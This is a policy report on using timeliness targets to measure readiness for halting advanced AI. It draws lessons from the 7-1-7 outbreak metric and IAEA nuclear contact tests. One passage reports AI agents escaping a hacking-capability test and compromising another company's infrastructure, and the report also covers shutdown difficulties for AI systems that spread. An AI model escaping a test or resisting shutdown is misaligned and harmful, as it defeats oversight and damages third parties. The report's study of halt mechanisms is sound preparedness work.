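# Timeliness targets as readiness metrics for an AI halt mechanism

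## What timeliness targets measure and what an AI halt would have to stop

A timeliness target sets a maximum time between two defined events in an emergency. Health ministries use these targets to judge how fast they detect outbreaks, and nuclear regulators use them to judge how fast a plant declares an emergency. Researchers and lawmakers now want a mechanism for halting the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). As with any emergency system that people seldom use, it is hard to know beforehand whether it would work in time.

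In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Jackson (2008) asked how certain the United States should be that its disaster response systems "will be able to deliver when called upon". He was writing for RAND, a US research institute, three years after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. The country had spent billions of dollars on equipment, plans and exercises, but he concluded that nobody fully knew what the money had bought.

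### Capacity and performance

Most attempts to measure readiness, meaning how likely a mechanism is to work as intended and in time, check for components such as a plan, a trained team and an up-to-date contact list. These capacity measures are useful because a response with a major piece missing will probably fail, but a response with every piece in place can fail too. Jackson observes that two towns may both have a plan, though one wrote its plan with care and the other wrote it to satisfy a requirement and never looked at it again. Staff also forget their training for rare events, and trained staff leave. A performance measure instead records what happened when people used the system, which in an emergency often means how long the response took.

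A fatal accident near Boston shows that a machine can have a stop control that nobody uses in time. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a subway escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone could press without permission, so it would have met a checklist requirement for an emergency stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

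Public health officials drew a similar lesson from COVID-19. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* criticizes the main international preparedness scores for relying on "static measures of capacity" rather than on how systems function in real conditions. The 7-1-7 target is one attempt to fix this. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to respond. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that researchers in Thailand timed 1,435 health events against the target and found that half met all three limits. Notification was on time in 73% of events, compared with 85% for detection and 83% for response, a weakness that counting laboratories would not have revealed.

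The available measures for AI are still mostly of capacity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. One criterion was whether the developer has a policy to put development on hold when it cannot control the risks well enough. Four companies tied for the best score, 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. These scores rate only what a policy says, so a company could earn full marks by rewriting its policy and still not know whether it needs an hour or a week to stop. Perez also found that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Of the forty AI laws, standards and corporate frameworks he surveyed, only seven contain any binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop.

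The choice of milestones in a timeliness target matters at least as much as the number of minutes. A milestone is a dated event that starts or stops a clock, and an interval is the time between two milestones. Suppose a fire starts in a kitchen at 14:00. A neighbour sees smoke at 14:06 and phones the fire service at 14:07. An engine arrives at 14:15, and the fire is out by 14:40. If the town's target is eight minutes from call to arrival, the crew has met it exactly, but the fire burned for fifteen minutes before the engine arrived, and seven of those passed before the clock started.

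Jackson makes two cautionary points about fire engines that also apply to AI. First, faster is not always better, because the value of a quick arrival depends on how long the rest of the response takes. Second, a fire service that can handle one fire is very different from one that can handle ten at once. Similarly, a company that quickly stops one model in a drill has shown little about how well six companies could stop their models on the same afternoon.

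### What a halt would cover

An AI halt is a deliberate stop to specified AI activities, such as training models, using them internally or offering them to the public, at one or more developers. The halt order may come from a company's management, a government or an international body.

The order's scope depends on how AI models work. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Post-training is later training that adjusts the model's skills and behaviour. Inference is running the model to get answers or actions. AI chips are the specialised processors that do all this work, usually by the thousand in data centres.

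Public access to a model is the most visible use that a halt would have to stop, and the developer can usually cut it off centrally. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from all users after a US government order. Internal use is harder to see from outside, because a developer's staff often work with unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after observing failures that its pre-release tests had not captured.

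A halt order would have to cover evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do. They are easy to leave out because they sound like a safety measure, but they involve running the model, sometimes with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) got out of a test of their hacking abilities, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. An order that exempted testing would have let that continue.

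Shutting down the chips during a training run stops the computation but leaves the most recent saved weights on disk, so the developer can easily resume training later. This is useful if the alarm was false, but it also makes it easier for a developer to cheat by resuming the run in secret.

The last item is the copying of weights. A copy that left the company before the halt order keeps working after it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. They also point out that if dangerous systems already exist, limits on training matter less and authorities have to concentrate on inference.

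An order can also act at different levels of the technology. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University briefing for policymakers, describes possible stops at each level, from the chips and buildings up to the network and software. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. Cutting power to one chip and cutting power to a data centre are both infrastructure stops, but the second causes far more collateral damage. The organisation able to carry out the stop may be a cloud provider or network operator that has never heard of the incident, rather than the developer.

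### The off-switch proposal

Barnett and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect that AI far more capable than humans would, by default, lead to human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher suggest the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as possible authorities.

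The two authors want a halt eventually, but their main, more modest request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They stress that building the infrastructure for a halt does not commit anyone to using it. If it were used, they foresee up to three stages: an emergency response to the immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and then a moratorium of years or longer. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the proposal notes that building the infrastructure could itself take years, which is the argument for starting before anyone agrees on a halt.

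The plan relies mainly on controlling chips, because advanced training needs many of them, large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and the supply chain depends on only a few companies. Barnett and Scher concede that this control could weaken if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed or if more countries learn to make their own. They also leave the design of the switch open. Their research questions include who would be in the chain of command, how many false alarms are tolerable, and how many chips a government could not quickly find.

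The July 2025 paper by Barnett and colleagues covers the technical part. It lists 35 interventions in six groups and grades the technology for each one. High means no technological hurdles remain, Medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and Low means there is no working prototype. The table counts the interventions at each grade.

| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
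| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories, shutting factories down | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of computing power | Limits on training runs, kill switches for chips in data centres | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting proliferation | Securing weights, restricting open release of models | 2 | 2 | 2 |
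| Research | Tracking key researchers, banning some lines of work | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Fifteen of the 35 need no new technology, including controls at the data centre. The eight at the bottom include hardware features that would let an authority check a chip's location remotely. The alternative that already works is to send inspectors, which is slower. The grades are preliminary estimates from a workshop paper, and MIRI calls the ideas a starting point on its page for *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The grades also measure capacity, so a grade of High does not indicate how many hours a government would need.

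In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues judge that switching off an AI system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward. They doubt that anyone could find every copy of a system that had spread to personal computers, and they are unsure whether shutting it down is technically feasible. The last-resort options they raise for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

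Technology may not be the main obstacle to stopping AI systems. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but lacked something it needed, which in 506 cases was legal or institutional authority. The pattern reversed for agentic systems, where 30 of 35 gaps were technical. That would be a problem for an AI halt, but the sample is small. Only six of the 30 gaps involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

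The case for building a way to halt AI is separate from the case for halting it. Many people reject the case for halting, but a person can oppose any slowdown and still assume that a halt would work. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that President Trump and his allies dismissed the industry's safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. That month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Vice President Vance likened the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026). Yet Trump also said that we "always have something to stop them", which Scribner (2026) read as a hint at kill switches in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

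The UK government turned down calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported the same month in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. There are decent reasons to be wary. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Barnett and Scher accept that a government could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and shared control can reduce the risk. Monitoring the world's AI chips would also greatly expand state power, even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

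### From emergence to staying halted

The popular picture of a kill switch begins with someone ready to use it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, this assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse. Meeting each of these conditions takes time, so an account of readiness must also cover the steps that come before someone uses the switch.

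| Step | When it is complete |
|---|---|
| Emergence | The dangerous activity begins |
| Detection | Someone recognises it as dangerous |
| Notification | The people with authority to act know about it |
| Decision | One of them issues a halt order |
| Halt | All the activity that the order covers has stopped |
| Verification | An independent party confirms the stop |
| Staying halted | No covered activity resumes until the authority lifts the order |

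Emergence, detection and notification are standard milestones in outbreak control, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* stresses the need to define each clearly. The later steps are specific to a halt. Time-to-halt is the time from the order to the full stop, and time-to-verify is the time from the claimed stop to independent confirmation.

A hypothetical example shows why the whole chain from detection to halt matters. If detection takes three days, notification six hours, the decision eighteen hours and the halt itself two hours, the dangerous activity runs for 98 hours. Halving the halt time saves one hour, while halving the detection time saves 36. For a planned halt with no emergency behind it, the clock starts at the decision, so detection and notification times don't count.

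Real events may not follow the table's order. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account. Hugging Face had partly stopped the intrusion before anyone notified OpenAI, the only company that could shut down the agents at their source.

The decision can also take longer than expected. Feldgoise and colleagues note that before issuing an order, officials may have to work out where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check the result.

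Timeliness targets suit staying halted least well, because it has no final milestone. The kind of moratorium Barnett and Scher have in mind could last decades, and a developer that stopped within the hour could start again the following week. At this stage, an inspector can instead measure the time between checks and how long a restart would go unnoticed.

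## The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks

The 7-1-7 target applies a chain of milestones much like the one above to outbreaks of infectious disease. It allows seven days from an outbreak's emergence to its detection, one day from detection to notification, and seven days from notification for responders to complete seven early actions, such as sending out an investigation team. Several governments have published how often they meet these limits. Their results show that a timeliness target can be useful, but also that its scores can easily mislead.

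### Where the numbers came from

Thomas Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a New York health organisation, proposed the target in *The Lancet* in July 2021. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how they arrived at the numbers. The Alliance is a partnership of governments and health organisations that promotes the target, and Resolve to Save Lives hosts its secretariat.

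Resolve's staff started from records of past outbreaks. In a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019, the median time was eight days for detection and three days for notification, so limits of seven days and one day were stricter than ordinary practice. The staff also compared the records with incubation periods, the time between infection and first symptoms, for diseases that tend to cause epidemics. African guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) already contained similar limits for detection and notification. There was less evidence for the seven-day limit on early response, because few studies had timed responses. The African guidelines recommended action within 48 hours of notification. Under 7-1-7, responders have more time but are expected to do more.

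The Alliance calls the resulting target "ambitious yet achievable". Choosing a target on that basis is sensible for improving a health system, but it doesn't establish how fast a response must be to stop an outbreak. A country could meet all three limits and still lose control of a fast-spreading disease.

International bodies took up the target within a few years. In August 2023, WHO introduced the early action review, an exercise built around the target that officials carry out while an outbreak is still under way. In *7-1-7*, WHO staff members Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023) welcomed the approach as a complement to the reviews WHO already recommended during and after large outbreaks. WHO then made 7-1-7 an outcome indicator in its programme of work for 2025 to 2028. The Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for outbreak preparedness, counts how many countries apply the target.

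In 7-1-7, notification means telling the first authority that has to act, often a district health office. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* warns against confusing this with notification under the International Health Regulations, which require governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Because the 24 hours start at the assessment, a government could meet this deadline even if its clinics had missed the disease for a month.

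### How to calculate a score

The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the dates is harder. For an endemic disease, which is always present in the area at some level, the date of emergence is the day new cases exceed their usual level by an amount officials fixed beforehand. For a non-endemic disease, it is the day the first known patient, or the first patient with a link to the outbreak, fell ill. For any other threat, it is the day the threat first meets the country's criteria for a reportable event.

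The detection date is the day anyone first records the event in any system, even a clinic's paper logbook. A suspicion is usually enough, because laboratory confirmation comes later as one of the seven response actions. The other six are to send investigators, assess the risk, start treatment and infection control in health facilities, begin countermeasures such as vaccination in the community, inform the public, and set up a coordinating body.

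*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, the report of the first pilot, expresses the target as three inequalities. In these, t₀ is the date of emergence, t_d of detection, t_n of notification, and t_r1 to t_r7 of the seven response actions.

- Detection: t_d − t₀ ≤ 7 days
- Notification: t_n − t_d ≤ 1 day
- Early response: max(t_r1, …, t_r7) − t_n ≤ 7 days

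The "max" means that the slowest of the seven actions determines the response time. An event has to meet all three limits, and time saved on one interval can't be used on another. An outbreak with intervals of eight, zero and one days therefore misses the target, even though its total of nine days is less than the 15 days the three limits add up to.

The Alliance's toolkit illustrates the calculation with a 2021 outbreak of Nipah virus in the Indian state of Kerala. Fruit bats carry the virus, and it had occurred in the district before.

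| Milestone | Date | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | August 29 | A 12-year-old boy had a fever and his family took him to a clinic | |
| Detection | September 3 | A doctor suspected Nipah and sent samples to a laboratory | 5 days |
| Notification | September 4 | Public health officials learned of the case | 1 day |
| Early response complete | September 6 | The last of the early response actions was in place | 2 days |

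The boy died on September 5. Investigators traced 240 of his contacts and other possible cases, and India declared the outbreak over on October 17, after 42 days without a new case. The district met the target comfortably, but that result depends on the boy having been the first patient. If investigators had found an earlier patient who fell ill on August 25, detection would have taken nine days and the district would have missed the target, even though doctors and officials had acted no differently.

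The method subtracts calendar dates, so its "one day" can last nearly 48 hours. A doctor who detects a case just after midnight on Monday and reports it late on Tuesday evening still meets the limit. This hardly matters for most outbreaks, but the measure would be far too coarse for an AI halt that takes hours.

Results also depend on which milestones are chosen. In the pilot, responders took their first action within a day of notification in 33 of 41 events, but completed all the actions within seven days in only 20. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, a study of a 2023 outbreak of Marburg virus in Tanzania, measured the time to the start of the response, which is a much easier target to meet. The Alliance's guidance is also slightly inconsistent. Its FAQ dates countermeasures from the day they begin, but an example in its toolkit uses May 15 as the date for a vaccination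 campaign that runs from May 5 to May 15. This is probably a mistake, but the ten-day difference exceeds the seven-day limit for early response.

### Results from seven countries

Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda took part in the pilot, which looked back at 41 events from 2018 to 2022. Officials chose serious events that represented their country's risks and had usable records, so the sample was not random. The people responsible for handling each event worked out its dates from old reports, and the findings were checked at a one-day workshop in each country. The countries met the detection limit in 22 events, the notification limit in 29, the response limit in 20, and all three in 11 (27%).

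The five countries missed the target in almost three out of four events, yet their median times came within a day of meeting it, at six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for early response. The Alliance advises countries to publish the share of events that met each limit instead of medians, because readers tend to mistake a good median for success.

The type of disease made a large difference. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target. None of the 10 outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever did, and early response to these outbreaks took a median of 31 days.

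Three national studies followed in 2026. Thailand applied the target to every infectious disease event that met its national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, so the cases were not hand-picked. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* put the country's score at 50%.

Data from Liberia cover the same 18 months. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, 58 of the 134 events that officials scored (43%) met the full target. Notification was on time in 98% of the scored events, but early response in only 59%. The share meeting all three limits rose from 41% in the first six months to 50% in the last six, but the change was not statistically significant. Of the 60 events in the last six months, 50 were mpox outbreaks. The researchers suggest that mpox is easier to detect because it causes visible skin lesions, so the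 mix of diseases may explain some of the rise.

*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of 58 events in Cambodia between January 2023 and July 2025, or 48%, met the full target. All 12 food poisoning outbreaks met it, but none of the six mpox events did, because officials detected every one of them too late. Mpox events did comparatively well in Liberia, so a country's score depends on more than which diseases it faces.

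### Missing dates and excluded events

The ranking these figures give, with Thailand first, Cambodia second and Liberia third, does not hold once the events that each study left out are considered. Thailand logged 1,435 events, but only 827 had all the dates needed for the calculation, and 410 of those, about half, met the target. Cambodia recorded 134 events and had timing data for 58.

If M of N events met the target and U have no score, the true share that met it lies between M/N, if every unscored event missed it, and (M + U)/N, if every unscored event met it.

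| Country | Events recorded (N) | Events scored | Met all three (M) | Published share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1,435 | 827 | 410 | 50% | 29–71% |
| Liberia | 138 | 134 | 58 | 43% | 42–45% |
| Cambodia | 134 | 58 | 28 | 48% | 21–78% |

Liberia has the lowest published score, but its score is by far the most reliable. If every unscored event had missed the target, Liberia would rank first and Cambodia last, so the real order is unknown.

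The published figures for Thailand and Cambodia are probably too high, because a team that handles an outbreak well is also more likely to record what it did and when. Mom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made Cambodia's performance look better than it was. In an extreme case, Thailand logged 14 outbreaks of central nervous system infections, but only one had complete dates. That one met the target, so the published score for the category is 100%.

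In Thailand, response dates were the hardest to find, and only 860 events had them. For each event, regional staff had to search several kinds of report and telephone local teams to fill the gaps, then type much of the same information into a second database. The missing dates therefore reflect how hard the data were to collect as well as how quickly teams responded.

Liberia left out only four events, one outbreak of yellow fever and three of mpox. The national laboratory had no reagents to confirm these diseases at the time and had to send samples abroad, and the researchers give this severe delay as the main reason they could not apply the target. This reason is worrying because slow laboratory confirmation is exactly the kind of failure the target is meant to expose. Counting the four events as misses lowers Liberia's score only from 43% to 42%, but a country that excluded all its worst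 delays on the same grounds could report almost any score.

Missing dates can also distort the results for events that stay in the study. When the pilot lacked a date for one of the seven response actions, its researchers used the latest date they had as the end of the early response. This can make a response look faster than it was, but never slower. Suppose officials learn of an outbreak on March 1 and complete six actions by March 6, but the laboratory confirms the disease only on March 20. The response took 19 days and missed the seven-day limit. If the laboratory's date is lost, the response is recorded as taking five days and meeting the limit. The Alliance recommends the same method when no estimate is available, but asks officials to state that a date is missing.

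Officials can also mark an action as not applicable, which removes it from the calculation. This makes sense for a minor event that needs no vaccination campaign, but it leaves room for judgement. In one case in the FAQ, responders took an action on day 30. The response took 30 days if that action should have been part of the early response, but it ended with the previous action, on day five, if the later action only became necessary afterwards. Officials who make this decision are often scoring their own work.

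The published tables contain errors. The yearly figures for Cambodia add up to 18 events that met the full target, but the stated total is 28. The Thai study concludes that no event in a hotel met the target, but its table shows that one of the seven with complete dates did. Neither error changes the broad picture, but both are reasons not to read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

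### Bottleneck reviews

Supporters of 7-1-7 would say this worry gives scores too much importance. For the Alliance, the target is "first and foremost about performance improvement", and officials use the score mainly to see where to look. The main work is a bottleneck review, in which the people who handled an outbreak work out what slowed them down and agree on how to fix it.

The review team starts by writing a short explanation of why it chose each milestone date. These notes help it find bottlenecks, which delayed a step, and enablers, which sped one up. The toolkit suggests asking "why?" up to five times. In its example, a specimen reached the laboratory late because the clinic had run out of cold packs. Nobody had ordered more because nobody was monitoring the stock, and no written procedure required anyone to do so. Buying cold packs would solve the problem once, but a written procedure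 might prevent it from coming back. The team then proposes specific remedies to a wider group of officials, who assign each one to someone and track whether it gets done.

Some of the best examples involve very small problems. A US health department waited several days for the passenger list of a flight that had carried someone with measles, and the review found that the department had the wrong phone number for the airport. After staff corrected the number, the list for a later mpox case arrived within a day. In a camp in Thailand, officials were slow to detect an outbreak of diarrhoea because aid workers were reporting through the wrong channel.

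The reviews also show that much of a delay can be outside the control of the officials whose performance the target measures. In Thailand, the most common bottleneck was patients waiting too long to seek care. In Liberia, responders lacked working motorbikes and fuel. In Cambodia, the authorities can cull a flock without paying compensation, so families who report sick poultry may lose income, and some sell or eat the birds instead.

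There is less evidence that the reviews identify the right causes. Liberian officials recorded 542 bottlenecks, 331 of them in cases that had met the time limit. When researchers compared these with the bottlenecks from missed limits, the only significant difference was that poor community knowledge of diseases was more common when detection was late. A fuel shortage may well slow every response, but if officials report it equally often for fast and slow responses, it can't explain why some were slow.

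It is also unclear how often a review leads to faster responses later. The Thai study lists bottlenecks but does not report what anyone did about them. One of the Alliance's strongest examples comes from Nigeria, where the median time to respond fell from six days to two after the government set up a fund that releases money quickly for outbreak investigations. This supports the idea of timing responses and removing the cause of delay, but Nigeria created the fund in February 2019, more than two years before anyone proposed 7-1-7.

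### Does meeting the target make outbreaks smaller?

Speed very likely matters. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in the 15 days that the target allows, so shortening that time by three days would halve the number of cases at the end of it. This is only arithmetic, and it assumes that nothing else slows the spread. One set of limits can't suit every disease equally well, because an outbreak that doubles every 15 days would grow only twofold in the same time.

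Supporters' evidence for the target itself consists of case studies. Amanda McClelland describes several successes in a Global Health Now opinion article, *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*. South Sudan ended a cholera outbreak with six confirmed cases and no reported deaths. El Salvador found 113 cases of malaria among people returning from work abroad, and none of them passed the disease on. McClelland is a senior vice president at Resolve to Save Lives and co-authored the five-country pilot, so she knows the target well but is not a neutral judge of it.

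These stories do not justify the word "proven". They come from Resolve's *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*, which collects successes, and a fair test would also need to include outbreaks that met the target and still grew large. In one of the article's main examples, Uganda missed the target. It took ten days to detect an Ebola outbreak in 2025, three more than the limit, although it began to respond within a day. If that was a success, and it may well have been, then a country can miss the target and still control an outbreak.

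A small outbreak may also be the cause of a fast response rather than its result. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* (Ssemanda, Kibwika and colleagues, 2024) describes a refugee family of 14 who crossed from South Sudan into Uganda, 13 of whom fell ill within hours of arriving. Health workers at the border suspected cholera at once, every part of the response was in place by the fifth day, and nobody died. The authors point out that the outbreak was small and produced no secondary cases, which may have made the time limits easier to meet. A small outbreak needs fewer investigators and less medicine, so responders tend to finish sooner even if their speed has no effect on its size.

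A better test would compare many outbreaks of the same disease in similar places to see whether those that met the limits ended with fewer cases and deaths. The pilot study proposed an evaluation of this kind in 2023. In January 2026 the Liberian study was still calling for research into whether meeting the target prevents illness, stops outbreaks from spreading and saves lives. Until somebody publishes such research, a good 7-1-7 score is evidence that officials acted promptly, but only indirect evidence that they protected people.

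### Slow diseases, uncertain dates and outbreaks nobody finds

Some Thai health officials who use the target told researchers that it does not suit diseases that develop slowly, such as leprosy or extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Doctors can diagnose ordinary tuberculosis quickly, but growing the bacteria to find out which drugs they resist takes 3 to 12 weeks. The one-day limit for notification starts at the first diagnosis, but officials send the notification only after tests confirm drug resistance, so they almost inevitably miss it.

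The Alliance replies that a single target keeps the system simple and is achievable for most infectious diseases. For the few where it isn't, the Alliance says officials should still look for ways to go faster and can report results separately for each disease. This is a fair answer if the purpose is to find bottlenecks. It works less well for a national score, which will depend partly on how many cases of these slower diseases a country has.

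The Thai researchers suggest a different solution for drug-resistant tuberculosis. They would measure detection from the first symptoms to the diagnosis of tuberculosis, and notification from the laboratory's confirmation of drug resistance to the report. This would be fair to the people responsible for each interval, but neither interval would include the weeks of laboratory work in between. A faster laboratory test could save more time than any improvement within the two measured intervals.

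Other Thai officials complained that the target is too generous. Thai law requires health workers to report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, within three hours and to investigate within 12. A team that takes a full day to report one of these diseases would meet the 7-1-7 target for notification but violate Thai law.

Uncertainty about the date of emergence is a harder problem, because officials often do not know that date when they first detect an outbreak. Staff in Thailand were unsure how to apply the definitions to a cluster of patients who fell ill on different days. In Cambodia, officials date the emergence of rabies from the day a patient comes to hospital with a dog bite, although the bite happened earlier. The Alliance advises officials to use the best information available, record the reasons for their choice, and recalculate the score when they learn new facts.

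That is probably the best anyone can do, but corrections are likely to mostly lengthen the time to detection, because further investigation tends to uncover earlier patients and move the date of emergence back. A score from the first week of an outbreak will often be too good, and a country that investigates thoroughly will look slower than one that stops at the first patient it finds. For endemic diseases, the date also depends on where officials set the threshold. A higher threshold makes the recorded date of emergence later and so shortens the time to detection, whether or not anyone intended to game the target.

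The last objection is that an outbreak nobody finds has no dates, so it never enters the calculation. The Alliance's FAQ does not address this. Suppose a country finds ten outbreaks in a year and meets the target in eight of them, for a score of 80%. It then trains its rural nurses and buys better tests, and the next year it finds the same ten plus another ten it would have missed before. If it detects all the additional ones late, its score falls to 40%, even though its health system has become better at finding disease.

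## IAEA tests of nuclear emergency contact points

A contact test avoids the undetected events and missing dates that weaken 7-1-7 scores. The tester knows when it sent the message and how many people should have replied, so it can count each missing reply as a failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, runs such tests on the offices that governments have named to send and receive warnings of nuclear accidents. In 2024, fewer than half of these offices confirmed a test message.

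### The duty to notify

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident. By the end of 2024, the convention had 134 parties.

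The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, covers accidents at listed facilities and activities, from reactors to the transport of radioactive waste. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Countries must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's safety. They may report other accidents voluntarily.

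After an accident of this kind, the country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. The IAEA must then pass the warning on, also forthwith. The country must "promptly" send whatever further details it has, including the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather forecast and any steps to protect the public.

"Forthwith" sets no maximum time and no starting milestone, so it is not a timeliness target. Suppose a reactor begins to leak at 02:00 and its operators realise this at 05:00. At 14:00 the ministry concludes that the wind may carry the radiation abroad, and it notifies the IAEA at 15:00. The notification took thirteen hours from the start of the leak, ten from its discovery, or one from the ministry's conclusion. The notification has to include the time of the accident, so outsiders can later work out the thirteen-hour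 figure, provided the country gave the true time.

The convention also has no penalty for a late warning. A country that feels wronged must spend up to a year trying to settle the dispute before it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Any country can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

The rule on contact points is much easier to check. Each party must name the authorities and the point of contact responsible for issuing and receiving warnings, and promptly tell the IAEA, which keeps the list, of any changes. These contact points "shall be available continuously", so a message sent at 3 a.m. is a fair test of compliance.

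### How ConvEx-1 works

The IAEA holds about five convention exercises, or ConvEx, each year. ConvEx-1 is the simplest of three levels. According to IAEA's *EPR exercises and training*, it tests the communication links with the contact points and the time they take to respond. The procedure has four steps:

1. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre sends a test message to the contact points on its list. The channels include email, fax and a secure website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE).
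2. Someone at each contact point confirms the message.
3. The centre checks whether the contact point got in touch within a set time.
4. The centre also confirms that the contact details on file are correct.

IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) mentions the "set time frame" but not its length. The length matters because a half-hour limit would test whether someone is on duty at night, while a contact point's staff could meet a twelve-hour limit by reading their email in the morning.

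It is also unclear how much warning governments get before a test. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), the agency plans to share the schedules of all three levels of exercise with governments to encourage more of them to take part. This makes sense for a large exercise that people have to travel to, but it could defeat the purpose of a contact test if the schedule is too precise. Governments that know only the month still have to staff the desk every night, but if they know the hour, they can make sure someone is there for the test.

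Of the other two levels, ConvEx-2 rehearses specific parts of a response, such as asking other countries for help, and ConvEx-3, held every three to five years, simulates a whole severe accident. The ConvEx-3 of June 2025, set at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant, lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries (IAEA, 2025).

These exercises take a lot of work. The Romanian national exercise that hosted a ConvEx-2 in October 2023 took 11 months to organise and involved more than 1,000 people, according to IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness*. One of its Romanian planners said the hardest part was keeping the players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". A real accident would probably require a good deal of improvisation, so even an exercise this large leaves out something important. The main advantage of a contact test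 is that organisers can repeat it every month, which they could not do with an exercise of this size.

### Fewer than half confirmed the message

The IAEA reports that the share of contact points that confirmed a test message fell from 51% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. It gives no reason for the fall and says only that it is working with the contact points to keep the channels effective. Two years are too few to establish a trend. An out-of-date contact list or a change in how the IAEA ran the tests could explain the fall as well as negligence could.

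The 42% is the share that confirmed a message "via" USIE "and through other communication channels such as email and fax". It is unclear whether they replied by at least one channel or by all of them, which would be a less alarming result. The IAEA does not state how many replied on time, so the share that met the limit could be lower. In the paragraph before the 42%, the agency describes participation in ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 as high for most exercises. Both statements could be true, for instance if a country counts as a participant when only one of its several contact points replies, but a reader can't tell whether this is the explanation.

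The review gives no results by country, which makes the figure far less useful. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 134 parties has one contact point. A rate of 42% would then mean that 56 replied and 78 did not. The countries most likely to have a serious accident are the roughly thirty with nuclear power plants, and they could all be among the 56 that replied or all among the 78 that did not.

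The worldwide rate of 42% also doesn't show whether the same contact points fail every time. If each one has a 58% chance of missing a message, and misses are independent, only about 34% will miss two in a row (0.58 × 0.58), so a second message would reach many of those that missed the first. If the same 58% fail every time, a second message won't help, and somebody has to fix the problems at those offices.

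Governments may know more than the public about the results of these tests. After a ConvEx-2 exercise in March 2020, the IAEA planned to post the results and its evaluation on USIE, which is open to official contact points but not to journalists or researchers. One reason to restrict access is that governments might stop taking part if poor results embarrassed them publicly. But the restriction also means that nobody outside the system can check whether a particular country has improved, and a country that never answers faces little pressure to change.

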